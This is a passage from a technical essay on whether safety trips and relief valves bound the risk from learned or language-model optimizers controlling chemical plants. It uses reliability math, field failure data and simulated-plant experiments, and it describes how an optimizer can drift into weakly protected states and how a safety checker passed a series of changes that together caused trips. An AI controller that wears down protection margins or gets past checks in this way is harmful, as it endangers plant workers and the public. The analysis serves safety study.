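Proponents of the bounding argument can attribute most of these cases to a missing or badly designed safety function. A separate high-temperature trip that opened the cooling-water valve would probably have saved the English batch. They can also point out that the computer in that accident was following simple instructions, so the accident is no reason to single out learned optimizers. Systems theorists do not reject protective equipment either. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper that draws on Leveson's work, lists interlocks among the most effective measures, along with removing the hazard altogether.

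The first answer is weaker than it looks, because the missing trip is easy to identify after the accident. The proof holds only if designers know beforehand which states the trip can recover from, and at Moerdijk they believed the dangerous reaction could not occur. The point about singling out learned optimizers is fairer, but a learned optimizer probably reaches unfamiliar combinations of settings sooner than people do, as the operators' phone calls at Yokkaichi suggest.

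### When profit leads toward missing protection

An optimizer may also move a plant toward the states where its protection is weakest. Layer of protection analysis uses an average failure probability for each layer, which works if causes occur without regard to where the protection is weak. A cooling pump, for example, does not stop more often because the trip is out of order. In the Kenexis episode on the failure-rate floor, Ed Marszal says that hazard analysis has mostly considered random hardware failures and random human failures, and that the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 added deliberate attacks. Nobody intends an optimizer to cause harm, but its behavior is not random either, because training systematically moves its policy toward profitable states, and those may be the states with the thinnest margins.

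The effect on the arithmetic can be large. Let w(x) be the share of demands that begin when the plant is in state x, and p(x) the probability that the trip fails to keep the pressure below 16 bar from there. The figure that belongs in the risk estimate is the weighted average

P = Σ w(x) p(x)

In the example reactor, p is 0.005 nearly everywhere. Below 86 °C it is 1, because the unreacted feed pushes the pressure above 16 bar even if the trip works. Suppose operators let the reactor run that cool 1% of the time, and the cooling pump is equally likely to stop at any moment. Then P is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 0.015. If an optimizer keeps the reactor below 86 °C half the time, P is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.005, or about 0.50. The trip then fails to hold the pressure about 34 times as often, even though the pump stops no more often and the safety system is unchanged.

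Whether real optimizers behave like this depends on whether higher profit coincides with missing protection. It does when safety margins cost money, as cooling, spare capacity and slow startups do. An optimizer whose objective counts the cost but not the margin will reduce them. People make the same trade. To save money, the company at the Bhopal pesticide plant in India turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic and reactive chemical cold, according to *Engineering a Safer World*. Leveson's 2004 paper takes from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen the idea that organizations drift toward the limits of safe practice through optimization rather than at random.

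The trips can also create the correlation. If the training simulator includes the 14 bar trip and the day of lost production that follows, the optimizer learns to stay away from 14 bar. A hazard with no trip carries no such penalty. Given two equally profitable ways to run the reactor, one near a trip and one near an unguarded hazard, training will favor the second. Bypassing the trip could have a similar effect on an optimizer that keeps learning on the live plant, since passing 14 bar would no longer stop production.

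The argument mostly fails for hidden hardware failures. A reactor with a seized shutoff valve makes as much product as one with a working valve, and its temperatures, flows and laboratory results are the same. Training cannot favor a difference that affects neither the optimizer's inputs nor its objective, so the 0.005 figure still holds. One exception is a shared physical cause. If the most profitable temperature also produced more of the polymer that plugs the pressure transmitters, the optimizer would raise the trip's failure rate without any information about the transmitters.

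Pursuing profit can also make a plant safer. At Yokkaichi, one of the goals for the program was a steady liquid level, and a steadier column presumably needs its protection system to act less often.

Defenders of the bounding argument have a strong reply, that the proof covers every policy, including a saboteur's, and that ordinary profit-seeking cannot exploit a gap that does not exist. In the example, raising the lower limit on the temperature setpoint from 85 to 87 °C closes the gap, whatever the network has learned. Engineers should tighten limits in this way wherever they know of a gap. But this does nothing for gaps they have not found, and one of the few ways to find those is to look at the operating conditions the optimizer has been moving the plant into.

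The table sets each objection against the condition of the bounding argument that it denies.

| Objection | Condition it denies | Observation that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk budget: the trip sometimes fails, so the number of demands matters | The trip acts | Alarms and trips per year before and after the optimizer took over, and failures found in proof tests |
| Koelemij: small moves use up the margin | The trip acts in time | How far the pressure would rise after a trip from the states the optimizer has actually visited |
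| Koelemij: authority can extend to the protection | The optimizer cannot alter the trip | An inspection of everything the optimizer can write to, including alarm lists and maintenance schedules |
| Leveson: parts that work as specified can combine to cause harm | The measurement is true, the trip acts in time, and the safe states exclude all the harm | The share of serious accidents in which every protective device worked as designed |
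| Selection: profit leads toward weak protection | The trip acts, and acts in time, as often as the average suggests | Whether the plant spends more time in weakly protected states under the optimizer than it did under operators |

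## How often shutdown functions and relief valves fail when needed

The estimates so far put the chance that the reactor's trip will fail when needed at 0.005. That number comes from a formula that combines how often the trip breaks without anyone noticing with how often technicians test it.

Call one complete path from pressure measurement through logic to shutoff valve a channel. Suppose it works perfectly just after a proof test, that hidden dangerous failures then occur at a constant rate λ per year, and that nobody finds one until the next test, T years later. The chance that the channel has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. It climbs from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. A demand can come at any moment in between, so the figure for the risk estimate is the average:

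(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

The same result follows from common sense, because a failure at a random moment between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average. If the channel fails once in 100 years (λ = 0.01) and technicians test it every year (T = 1), it is out of action for six months per century, or 0.005 of the time, which is within the SIL 2 band. Testing every two years would give 0.01, the upper limit of SIL 2.

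Multiplying the trip's 0.005 by the relief valve's 0.01 gives the earlier figure of one demand in 20,000 on which both fail. The product assumes that the two fail independently, so it is too low if even a small share of their failures have a common cause. If one trip failure in a hundred had a cause that also blocked the relief valve, that would add 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005 and double the result.

Test schedules also matter a little. If technicians test both devices at the same interval and during the same shutdown, both are least reliable in the same months, and the average probability that both fail together is a third higher than the product of their individual averages.

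### Why a second channel adds less than expected

An owner who needs a probability of failure on demand below 0.005 can install a second channel, with its own transmitter, logic and valve, so that either one can stop the feed. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. For the reactor, that average is about 0.000033, or 1/150 of the figure for one channel.

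Engineers usually allow for common-cause failures by assuming that some fraction β of each channel's failures hits both channels at once. Those failures behave as if there were only one channel and contribute βλT/2. The rest still have to coincide by chance. With β at 5%:

(0.95 × 0.01)²/3 + 0.05 × 0.01/2 ≈ 0.00003 + 0.00025 = 0.00028

Once shared causes of failure are counted, the second channel makes the trip 18 times less likely to fail when needed, rather than 150 times. Shared causes account for about nine tenths of the remaining failure probability. A third channel would hardly help, because it would reduce only the part that comes from independent failures.

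The Norwegian oil industry's standard assumption for valves was a β of roughly 5% until Hauge, Hoem and colleagues at the research institute SINTEF checked it against experience in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). Working with staff from six oil and gas installations, they reviewed about 12,000 of the installations' maintenance notifications. Of 279 hidden dangerous failures in shutdown valves, 68 came from just 12 shared events. They recommended a β of 12% for shutdown valves, 11% for relief valves and 15% for transmitters, where the industry's handbook had 5 or 6%. (These values are lower than 68/279 because an event that disables two valves usually spares many similar ones.) With β at 12%, the two-channel trip fails in about 0.00063 of demands, which is only eight times better than a single channel.

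Even 12% is an average over very different sites. The estimate for shutdown valves ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another.

The causes were often mundane. Nineteen valves closed too slowly because of badly designed hydraulic connections. Eleven were the wrong type, built to open when they lost their supply in a place where they had to close. Any duplicates from the same order would have had the same fault.

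The example reactor has three pressure transmitters but only one shutoff valve. Hauge and colleagues counted 44 hidden dangerous failures of pressure transmitters in 32 million operating hours, or 0.012 per transmitter per year. If any two of the three transmitters can trip the reactor, then with annual tests and a β of 15%, the set would fail in about 1 in 1,000 demands. Most failures of the trip would therefore come from the valve.

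### What the formula leaves out

λT/2 describes equipment whose owner has done everything right. In Bukowski, Goble and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Maintenance Actions on the PFDavg*, the assumptions are set out one by one: the owner chose a suitable device, installed it correctly and in working order, maintained it on schedule, and tested it completely and on time. Bukowski and colleagues then looked at what had actually happened to a failure-prone group of small, low-pressure relief valves at the Savannah River Site, a US Department of Energy site in South Carolina.

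In 195 tests, 13 valves were stuck shut. Bukowski and colleagues attributed six of these failures to causes the site could not reasonably have prevented, such as a manufacturer fitting the wrong spring, and the other seven to the site itself. Of those seven valves, four had stayed in service 11 to 15 months past their test date, one stood outdoors without weather protection, and two contained a carbon steel part that corroded. The six unavoidable failures alone give a failure rate (λ) of 0.008 a year, and all 13 give 0.018, so counting only the unavoidable failures would have understated the rate by a factor of about two.

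Some relief valves are already stuck when they go into service because the disc has bonded to its seat. *Analysis of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Proof Test Data* (2018) describes this as a confirmed physical effect, and Bukowski and colleagues estimate that it affects 0.8% of new valves of the kind they studied. For the reactor's relief valve, that would raise the failure probability from 0.01 to about 0.018. A shorter test interval would not reduce this increase, but testing each valve just before installation would, and Savannah River does this.

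The formula also excludes design and specification errors. A shutoff valve that closes too slowly for the reactor still passes every test of whether it closes. A valve that takes a minute to close is fast enough after a cooling failure, but it uses up most of the 90 seconds available when the feed valve is wide open.

Then there are tests that miss some failures. A technician who sends an artificial signal to the logic unit checks the logic and the valve but not the connection between vessel and transmitter, which may be plugged. Suppose the annual test finds 90% of the failures that can occur in the reactor's trip, and the other 10% remain until the owner replaces the equipment after 15 years. The average becomes

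0.9 × 0.01 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 15/2 = 0.0045 + 0.0075 = 0.012

and the trip is no longer SIL 2. At one installation in the SINTEF study, ten valves on risers, the pipes that bring oil and gas up from the seabed, closed properly at normal pressure but not at low pressure, which was one of the conditions in which they had to close.

Testing can also fix a faulty valve before anyone records the fault. One of the Savannah River valves needed 3.2 times its set pressure to open, then opened three more times at almost exactly the right pressure. If only the second test had been recorded, the valve would have appeared to work perfectly, but in a real overpressure it has to open correctly the first time. Havtil, which regulates safety at Norway's offshore and onshore petroleum facilities, warns in *Landanlegg utviklingstrekk 2025* (2026) that valves at onshore plants sometimes fail a test, are tested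 again and are recorded as passing.

### How operating conditions change λ

λ depends on what the device is exposed to as well as on the device itself, although the formula treats it as a property of the device. Mitchell, Gross and Harris (2012) reported in *Estimated SIL Levels and Risk Comparisons for Relief Valves* that valves handling liquids at Savannah River had an average failure probability of about 0.013, compared with 0.006 for valves handling air, gas or steam, although the same workshop tested them all. Hauge and colleagues found relief valves blocked by sand, by process fluid that had got inside, and by hydrate (an ice-like solid of gas and water) after the pipe heating failed. For shutdown valves, the thesis *Modified Failure Rates for Safety Instrumented Systems* also found strong relationships between reliability and some of the valves' characteristics.

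An optimizer that moved the reactor to a temperature where more polymer forms could therefore make both the relief valve and the pressure transmitters less reliable. Suppose the valve has a failure rate of 0.005 a year and technicians test it every four years. Its probability of failing when needed is then 0.01. If polymer at the inlet triples the failure rate, that probability rises to 0.03, and the estimated frequency of a burst after a cooling-pump failure rises from 0.5 to 1.5 per million years, which exceeds the owner's limit for all causes combined.

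Nobody seems to have measured whether a learned optimizer does this in practice. The same policy change could just as well reduce fouling, if fouling also hurt the yield. But even if an owner has shown that the optimizer cannot write to the safety system, the optimizer may still affect λ.

### Relief valves tested after removal from service

Relief valves suit reliability studies unusually well because a workshop can remove one from the plant, raise the pressure beneath it and see when it opens. Watson, Gross and Harris (2015), in *Statistical Performance Evaluation of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Reliability Improvements*, analyzed 1,447 used valves that Savannah River had tested between 2003 and 2014, after an average of 3.9 years in service. Fifteen (1.0%) did not open below 1.5 times their set pressure, the usual criterion for a valve that is stuck shut. Another 14 opened at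 between 1.3 and 1.5 times their set pressure, which also counts as a failed test.

These results fit the example reactor well. Mitchell and colleagues had earlier analyzed 935 of the same site's valves and estimated that 2.5% of those handling air, gas or steam would fail within five years (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 4.1%). That is about 0.005 a year, so with a test every four years λT/2 gives 0.01. The formula somewhat overestimated the probability of failure for these valves, giving 0.0097 where the curve that Mitchell and colleagues fitted gave 0.0060, because failures became more likely as the valves aged and so stayed hidden for less time before the next test.

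However, a valve on a bench is clean, upright and attended by a technician, so Mitchell and colleagues applied correction factors from an American Petroleum Institute guide. These assume that 1.4% of the valves that pass on the bench would have failed in the plant, and that 11.4% of those that fail on the bench would have worked. With these factors, a failure probability of 0.01 on the bench becomes about 0.023 in service, and no amount of testing can bring a relief valve within the SIL 2 range. The factors are general allowances and were not measured at Savannah River, so the true figure could well be closer to the bench result.

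Some devices fail much less often. Bukowski, Goble and Harris (2021), in *Comparison of Valve Failure Rates Estimated from Field Failure Data*, report one failure among 271 relief valves of a single soft-seated model in 9.3 million operating hours, or about 0.001 failures per valve per year. They also report no failures among 60 gate valves on a North Sea platform in 1.05 million hours. Rates predicted from the valves' design and the quality of site maintenance fell within the 70% confidence intervals of the observed rates. However, those intervals are wide because there were so few failures, and for the gate valves the upper end is 12 times the lower. One of the three researchers also works for the company that sells the prediction method.

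### Shutdown valves and relief valves in Norway

Norway has the largest public record of tests on shutdown functions and relief valves. Companies report routine test results every year, and Havtil (2026) publishes the offshore figures alongside industry norms for the share of tests that may fail. *Risk Level Project in Norwegian Oil and Gas* (Vinnem, 2025) notes that some of the data in this reporting program are submitted voluntarily.

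The table shows the share of devices that failed when tested. That share estimates λT, so the average failure probability over the test interval is about half that share. The offshore shares are averages that weight every facility equally, regardless of how many tests it ran.

| Equipment | Source | Tests | Failed | Half of that | Norm for failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valves, offshore, 2025 | Havtil | about 5,000 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 4% |
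| Relief valves, onshore, 2006–2025 | Havtil | 63,182 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Relief valves stuck shut, Savannah River, 2003–2014 | Watson and colleagues | 1,447 | 1.0% | 0.5% | – |
| Riser shutdown valves, offshore, 2025 | Havtil | about 1,300 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Emergency shutdown valves, onshore, 2006–2025 | Havtil | 16,952 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 1% |
| High-integrity pressure protection and quick-closing valves, onshore, 2008–2025 | Havtil | 12,049 | 0.4% | 0.2% | – |

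On average, relief valves fail less often than their norm allows, but shutdown valves exceed theirs. At all seven onshore plants, the long-run average rate at which shutdown valves fail to close is above 1%. Offshore, 14 of 71 facilities exceeded the relief-valve norm in 2025 even though the average was well below it, so a national average is a poor guide to any particular plant.

High-integrity pressure protection systems do the same job as the reactor's trip, cutting off the source of pressure before a vessel or pipe exceeds its limit. They have the best record in the table, but 21 of their 52 failures came in 2022, when one plant had a high share of failures, and four years had none. This clustering looks more like the result of a shared cause than of independent wear.

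Shutdown valves did worse in the maintenance records that SINTEF examined than in the regulator's figures. The 279 failures amount to nearly 0.10 per valve per year, ten times the rate assumed for the reactor's whole trip. In more than half of these failures, the valve closed too slowly. Valves that did not close at all account for about 0.04 failures per valve per year, which with annual tests means a failure probability of 0.02, or SIL 1. Part of the gap may come from different valves and test intervals. Part may also come from the method, since the SINTEF team read individual notifications with staff who knew the equipment, whereas the regulator relies on the companies' own counts of passes and failures.

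At the onshore average failure rates for emergency shutdown valves and relief valves, the reactor's shutdown function and relief valve would both fail in about one demand in 5,400, instead of the assumed one in 20,000. The least favorable figures, which combine SINTEF's rates for both kinds of valve with the reactor's test intervals of one and four years, give one in 600. The most favorable, from the pressure protection systems and the Savannah River bench tests, give about one in 90,000.

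Even the worst of these combinations prevents a burst in more than 99.8% of demands. Tens of thousands of tests support the claim that installed protection usually works, and with it the modest claim that protection reduces the harm from a bad optimizer by a large factor. But the estimates differ by a factor of 150, and they all multiply two failure probabilities as if the devices failed independently. If the combined protection fails once in 5,400 demands, the owner's limit of one burst in a million years allows only one demand on the trip about every 185 years. The cooling pump alone causes one per century, so the limit is already exceeded before the optimizer causes any.

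### Data that would settle the question

Under the Bureau of Indian Standards' version of the guidance to IEC 61511, owners should periodically review their assumed failure rates, and may need to change the design if the real rates are worse. One plant's experience is rarely enough to check these rates. To show with 95% confidence that the reactor's trip fails in no more than 0.005 of demands, the owner would need about 600 demands without a failure. At one demand every 50 years, that would take 30,000 years. Tests provide evidence faster, since 300 years of combined service across many similar trips, with no failures found, would show that λ is no higher than 0.01 per year. But pooling the data works only if the trips are similar, and the differences between facilities suggest that many are not.

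The assumption that the trip and the relief valve fail independently is the least tested part of the estimate, because existing records cover each type of device separately. The two sets of records could be matched vessel by vessel to test it. If 2.5% of shutdown valves and 3% of relief valves fail their tests independently, both should fail in the same test round on seven or eight vessels out of 10,000. If the matched records showed thirty, multiplying the two rates would underestimate joint failures by a factor of four. The records would also have to include causes. For seven of the eleven shared relief valve failures that Hauge and colleagues found, the notifications did not include the reason neighboring valves had failed together.

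For relief valves, the most useful measurement is the pressure at which the valve first opens, because it shows small changes before valves start to fail outright. When Savannah River improved its maintenance, the share of valves opening at 1.1 times their set pressure or higher fell from 9.5% to 5.2%, a statistically significant change. The share opening at 1.3 times or higher fell from 2.3% to 1.2%, but there were too few such valves to rule out chance. A company with optimizers on some of its units could compare opening pressures before and after switching them on, using the units without optimizers as a control. If the pressures rose only where the optimizer had changed the temperature or composition, that would be good evidence that the optimizer was degrading a protection layer it cannot write to.

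## How an optimizer changes the number of demands, and what that does to risk

About once in 100 years, the example reactor's trip breaks without anyone noticing, and it stays broken until the next annual test. The failure matters only if the pressure reaches 14 bar before that test. The chance of that depends on the demand rate, which an optimizer can change just by running the reactor differently.

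### From demands to unprotected events

An unprotected event is a demand that arrives while the trip is broken. It does not necessarily burst the vessel, because there is still a relief valve. Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011), in *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?*, note that a failed safety function becomes a demand on the next layer, which in the reactor is that valve. To keep the calculation simple, we leave out the operator, so every upset reaches the trip.

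Let λ be the rate of hidden failures, T the time between tests and D the number of demands per year, arriving at random. Suppose the trip breaks when a time u remains before the next test. The chance that no demand arrives in that time is e^(−Du), so the chance of an unprotected event is 1 − e^(−Du). The trip is about equally likely to break at any moment between two tests, so u can be anything from 0 to T, and the average chance is

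(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−Du)) du = 1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)

Multiplying by the failure rate gives the number of unprotected events per year:

H ≈ λ[1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

This is an approximation that works when λT is small. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* derives a closed form for all demand rates, but for the reactor the difference is negligible. With λ = 0.01 a year and T = 1 year, the results are:

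| Demands per year | Unprotected events per year | One event every | Unprotected events per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 2,070 years | 0.0048 |
| 1 | 0.0037 | 270 years | 0.0037 |
| 10 | 0.0090 | 110 years | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 101 years | 0.0001 |

The 0.1 in the top row is about the lowest failure rate that IEC 61511 allows an analyst to assume for an ordinary control system. If an optimizer causes ten demands a year instead, unprotected events become nearly nineteen times as frequent, even though the trip and its test schedule are the same. This refutes the claim that the optimizer's behavior is irrelevant to safety.

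The same table supports the claim that protection limits the harm. A hundredfold increase in demands, from 0.1 to 10 a year, raises the number of events only nineteenfold, and a further tenfold increase adds only 10%. H never exceeds λ, because the trip must break before it lets a demand through, and the formula counts one event per break.

For the reactor, this ceiling is too high. If the relief valve fails one time in 100, the worst possible optimizer would burst the vessel 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years, while the owner's limit is once in a million years. For the demand rate not to matter, the trip would have to break no more than once in 10,000 years. Even adding a second channel would not achieve this, because with 5% of failures shared, both channels would still break together once in 2,000 years.

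The ceiling also depends on people investigating when the trip fails to act. If the relief valve opens, the pressure falls, and nobody asks why the trip did nothing, every later demand before the next test is unprotected too. With ten demands a year, this gives 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 unprotected events a year, five times the ceiling.

Running the plant during repairs can also remove the upper limit on the rate of unprotected events. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues simulated a safety function with two channels in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (2015). As demands became more frequent, the rate of unprotected events leveled off if operators took the plant offline to repair both channels, but kept rising if the plant ran during the repair.

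Eisinger and colleagues also found that, over part of the range, more demands made the two-channel system safer. Each demand was an extra test that could reveal one broken channel before the other failed. But this requires somebody to check every component after a trip, because a successful trip of the example reactor shows only that two of its three pressure transmitters work.

Finally, the ceiling applies only to events caused by broken equipment. Below 86 °C, even a working trip cannot hold the reactor's pressure, so every demand counts as an unprotected event, and these events increase in proportion to demands.

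### What happens to a SIL chosen for rare demands

Engineers usually multiply the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand, which is accurate only in the top row or two of the table. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* gives an example of where it fails. A trip that breaks once in 25 years and is tested annually has a probability of failure on demand of 0.02. At 100 demands a year, the multiplication gives two accidents a year, even though the trip breaks only 0.04 times a year.

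King, a reliability specialist at ABB Consulting, uses a slightly different formula, H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2)), which he takes from the safety engineer Trevor Kletz. In this formula, every hidden failure lasts exactly half a test interval. At ten demands a year it gives 0.0099 for the reactor instead of 0.0090, so the choice of formula hardly matters.

The standards handle the change in behavior by dividing safety functions into modes. A function that faces no more than one demand a year is in low-demand mode, and one that faces more is in high-demand mode. In continuous mode, the function keeps the plant safe as part of normal operation. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* (Hokstad, 2014) calls the distinction between low and high demand "somewhat arbitrary", and H does not change abruptly at one demand a year.

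The mode does affect the safety integrity level, though. In high-demand mode an analyst may rate a function by its dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 2 then means a rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The reactor's trip breaks 0.01 times a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, just above that band. So the same trip is SIL 2 at 0.1 demands a year and SIL 1 at ten.

The hardware requirements in IEC 61511 also depend on the mode. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) says that a SIL 2 function must still work after one hardware fault in high-demand mode, but that this isn't required in low-demand mode. The example reactor has only one shutoff valve, so it would fail the high-demand requirement even if the valve were more reliable.

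Suppose the designers chose SIL 2 because they expected 0.1 demands a year and wanted no more than 0.0005 unprotected events a year. With ten demands a year, the old multiplication gives a required failure probability of 0.00005, which is SIL 4. It is more sensible to use the hourly failure rate, which means the trip may break no more than about 0.0005 times a year, or SIL 3. The installed trip meets neither requirement. More frequent testing could make up for this in theory, but technicians would have to test the trip every four days.

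Lundteigen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a flare system whose shutoff function receives two to five demands a year. When they raised the rate from two to 20, the required probability of failure on demand moved from SIL 2 to SIL 3, and the necessary test interval fell from about 100 days to 10. They considered testing that often unrealistic and expected it to wear out the equipment. The required hourly failure rate did not change with the number of demands.

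An owner who watches only the last column of the table could miss the problem. At ten demands a year, fewer than one in a thousand is unprotected, which looks like SIL 3 performance. The trip seems to have improved, but the relief valve has to open nineteen times as often. For this reason, Eisinger and colleagues warn that a probability of failure on demand is not an acceptance criterion without a specified demand rate.

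King's paper contains the best engineering support for treating the demand rate as irrelevant. He writes that in high-demand mode, the analyst can disregard how often the initiating causes occur and any protection that acts before the trip. His example is a drum in an oil and gas plant where staff expected 22 demands a year on a high-pressure function. Two further relief devices backed up the function, and SIL 1 was enough. If an optimizer doubled the demands to 44 a year and the function were tested annually, unprotected events would increase by about 2%.

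Few safety functions are in this position. Specialists gave King figures for 273 functions in five groups, and 8 were in high-demand mode. These were not a random sample, but they suggest that for most trips, risk rises with the number of demands. For a trip that faces one demand in ten years, doubling the demands almost doubles the risk. The safety consultancy exida adds, in *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, that owners cannot check the assumed rate before the plant operates, and that risk can exceed the tolerable limit if the real rate is higher.

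### Why optimizers run close to limits

An optimizer is likely to affect the demand rate because a plant is often most profitable when it runs at a limit. For example, feeding a reactor faster makes more product. If each extra tonne still earns more than it costs when the cooling reaches its maximum, the best feed rate is the highest one the cooling can handle. The optimum lies inside the limits only if profit peaks at a lower feed rate, for instance because by-products increase. When profit and limits are both linear in the setpoints, there is always an optimum at a corner where several limits meet.

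A plant's operating conditions fluctuate, so engineers keep the average some distance from the limit. Better control reduces the fluctuation, which lets the owner move the average closer to the limit and make more money. Whether this adds demands on the safety system depends on how much closer the average moves.

Suppose a variable follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and its average is k standard deviations below a trip limit. A formula that Stephen Rice published in the 1940s gives the rate at which the variable crosses the limit:

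ν = ν₀ e^(−k²/2)

Here ν₀ is the rate at which the variable rises through its average. Cutting the margin from 5 to 4 standard deviations multiplies the number of crossings by e^((25 − 16)/2) = e^4.5, or about 90.

Say the reactor also has a trip that stops the feed when the vessel is 90% full. The operators keep the vessel 60% full on average, and the level has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so the margin is 5 standard deviations. The level rises through its average once an hour, and at that margin the level trip faces a demand about once in 31 years. An optimizer then halves the standard deviation to 3 points. It also raises the average to 78%, because a fuller vessel gives the feed longer to react. The margin is now 4 standard deviations, and the trip faces about three demands a year.

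The trip has gone from low-demand to high-demand mode, even though an operator looking at the trend would see a much steadier level than before. If the trip is as reliable as the pressure trip, unprotected events are 42 times as frequent. This result is slightly optimistic because it assumes that ν₀ stays the same, whereas a controller that removes slow swings but leaves the quick ones makes the level cross its average more often.

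However, most of the optimizer's gain did not raise the demand rate. With the smaller standard deviation, an average of 75% would have kept the margin at 5 standard deviations and the demand rate unchanged. The last three percentage points caused the entire increase, so limiting the level setpoint to 75% would have prevented it. But that limit is safe only while the optimizer keeps the level steady. If the optimizer stops working and the old fluctuations return at an average of 75%, the margin drops to 2.5 standard deviations and demands on the trip occur about once a day.

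The factor of 90 is unreliable because it assumes a Gaussian distribution. Nobody can confirm from plant data that a variable is Gaussian five standard deviations from its average, because a Gaussian variable spends only about nine seconds a year beyond that point. Heat-producing reactions are likely to have more large upward excursions than a Gaussian distribution would have, because a hotter mixture reacts faster. A fully open control valve has the same effect because it can no longer counteract a rise. If the distribution fell off exponentially instead, the same reduction in margin would multiply the crossings by only four, but the trip would have faced far more demands before the reduction.

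Many demands also have causes other than ordinary fluctuation. If the cooling pump stops, the reactor's pressure reaches 14 bar from any normal starting point, so a smaller margin does not add a demand, although it leaves the operator less time. A smaller margin does add demands from moderate disturbances, such as a brief change in feed composition, which used to pass without reaching the limit.

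### Language models in charge of a simulated plant

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used to compare control schemes since 1993. Its reactor, separator and stripper (a column that removes dissolved gas from the liquid product) are linked by recycled gas, so a disturbance in one soon affects the others. Interlocks stop the plant if the reactor's temperature or pressure gets too high, or if any of the three vessels holds too much or too little liquid.

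In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) put language models in the role of a control-room supervisor for this plant. Ordinary control loops kept running underneath. The models could change nine setpoints within limits, switch on control functions that engineers had prepared, run one of four procedures, order a shutdown, or do nothing. They could not move valves. Before a change to the setpoints or control functions took effect, a checker simulated the next six hours and rejected the change if it made a trip more likely.

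Alhazmi used 13 scenarios, each with three sets of measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes of 48 simulated hours each. In 15 episodes, a disturbance was severe enough to trip the plant under basic control (the ordinary loops without the advanced functions). In another 15, the right response was to do nothing. The other nine involved a change of product grade.

| Supervisor | Trips in 39 episodes | Interventions in the 15 episodes that needed none | Average production (m³) |
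|---|---|---|---|
| None (basic control) | 15 | 0 | 754 |
| Conventional advanced control | 0 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Nine fixed rules | 0 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 1,058 |

The interlocks and disturbances were the same in every row, but the number of trips ranged from 0 to 15. This is direct evidence that the choice of control program can change the demand rate, and here the language models mostly reduced it. Across 60 runs of the 15 severe episodes, they kept the plant running in 59.

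In the 96 runs where basic control alone would have been enough, the models tripped the plant twice. If both rates held on a real plant, severe disturbances would have to occur more than about four times a year for the models to prevent more trips than they caused. Two trips are far too few for a reliable figure, but the calculation shows why a supervisor tested mainly on emergencies can look better than it would in ordinary service.

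One of those two trips occurred in an episode that needed no action. The feed composition was varying and the reactor pressure was still close to normal when GLM-5.2 diagnosed a combination of faults. Over the next five and a half hours, it cut production by 25%, switched on both sets of advanced control functions and moved several setpoints. These changes caused a large oscillation downstream, and the stripper drained until its low-level interlock tripped. The models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that called for no action, and the other 39 interventions did not trip the plant. In all 60 runs, the models had been told to leave self-correcting disturbances alone and given an exact forecast of what would happen if they took no action.

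The second GLM-5.2 trip happened during a grade change, when the model dropped a correct diagnosis and wrongly diagnosed a feed loss. Sonnet-5 at low effort tripped the plant in one of the severe episodes after mistaking a composition problem for a sticking valve.

Every change that took effect in these three episodes had passed the checker. It examined one change at a time over six hours, but the oscillations built up across several changes over 10 to 22 hours. Koelemij's warning about small steps that each look plausible applies to automatic checkers as well as operators.

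All 15 trips under basic control were on reactor pressure, and all three under the language models were on the stripper level. An owner who counted only the total would see a large improvement and miss that the stripper's interlocks could now be inadequate if designers had expected almost no demands on them and chosen their reliability accordingly.

The comparison with conventional advanced control is the most favorable to the bounding argument. Advanced control produced more than any language model and ran closer to the 3,000 kPa limit at which the interlock acts, with an average peak of 2,797 kPa in the severe episodes against 2,774 kPa for Sonnet-5 at high effort. It never tripped the interlock in the 39 episodes, so running near a limit does not necessarily cause demands if the controller suits the plant. In a separate set of 192 episodes without language models, advanced control tripped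 the interlock three times and basic control tripped it 57 times. The three trips in the 156 episodes supervised by language models are too few to show that these models are any worse than conventional control.

### A specification on the limit

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) shows what happens when the margin is zero. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. A program that Rosenthal calls a gate ran a copy of the simulated column 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets and checked nine constraints. If the copy violated any of them, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last accepted targets.

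The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals over 200 runs. A single constraint, an upper limit of 99% on the purity of the top product, caused 534 of these blocks. The specification for that product was also 99%, and after most disturbances the ordinary controllers settled the purity between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points above it, which violated the limit. At one operating point where the model otherwise behaved well, the gate rejected the specification itself, and all 50 runs ended at the first step.

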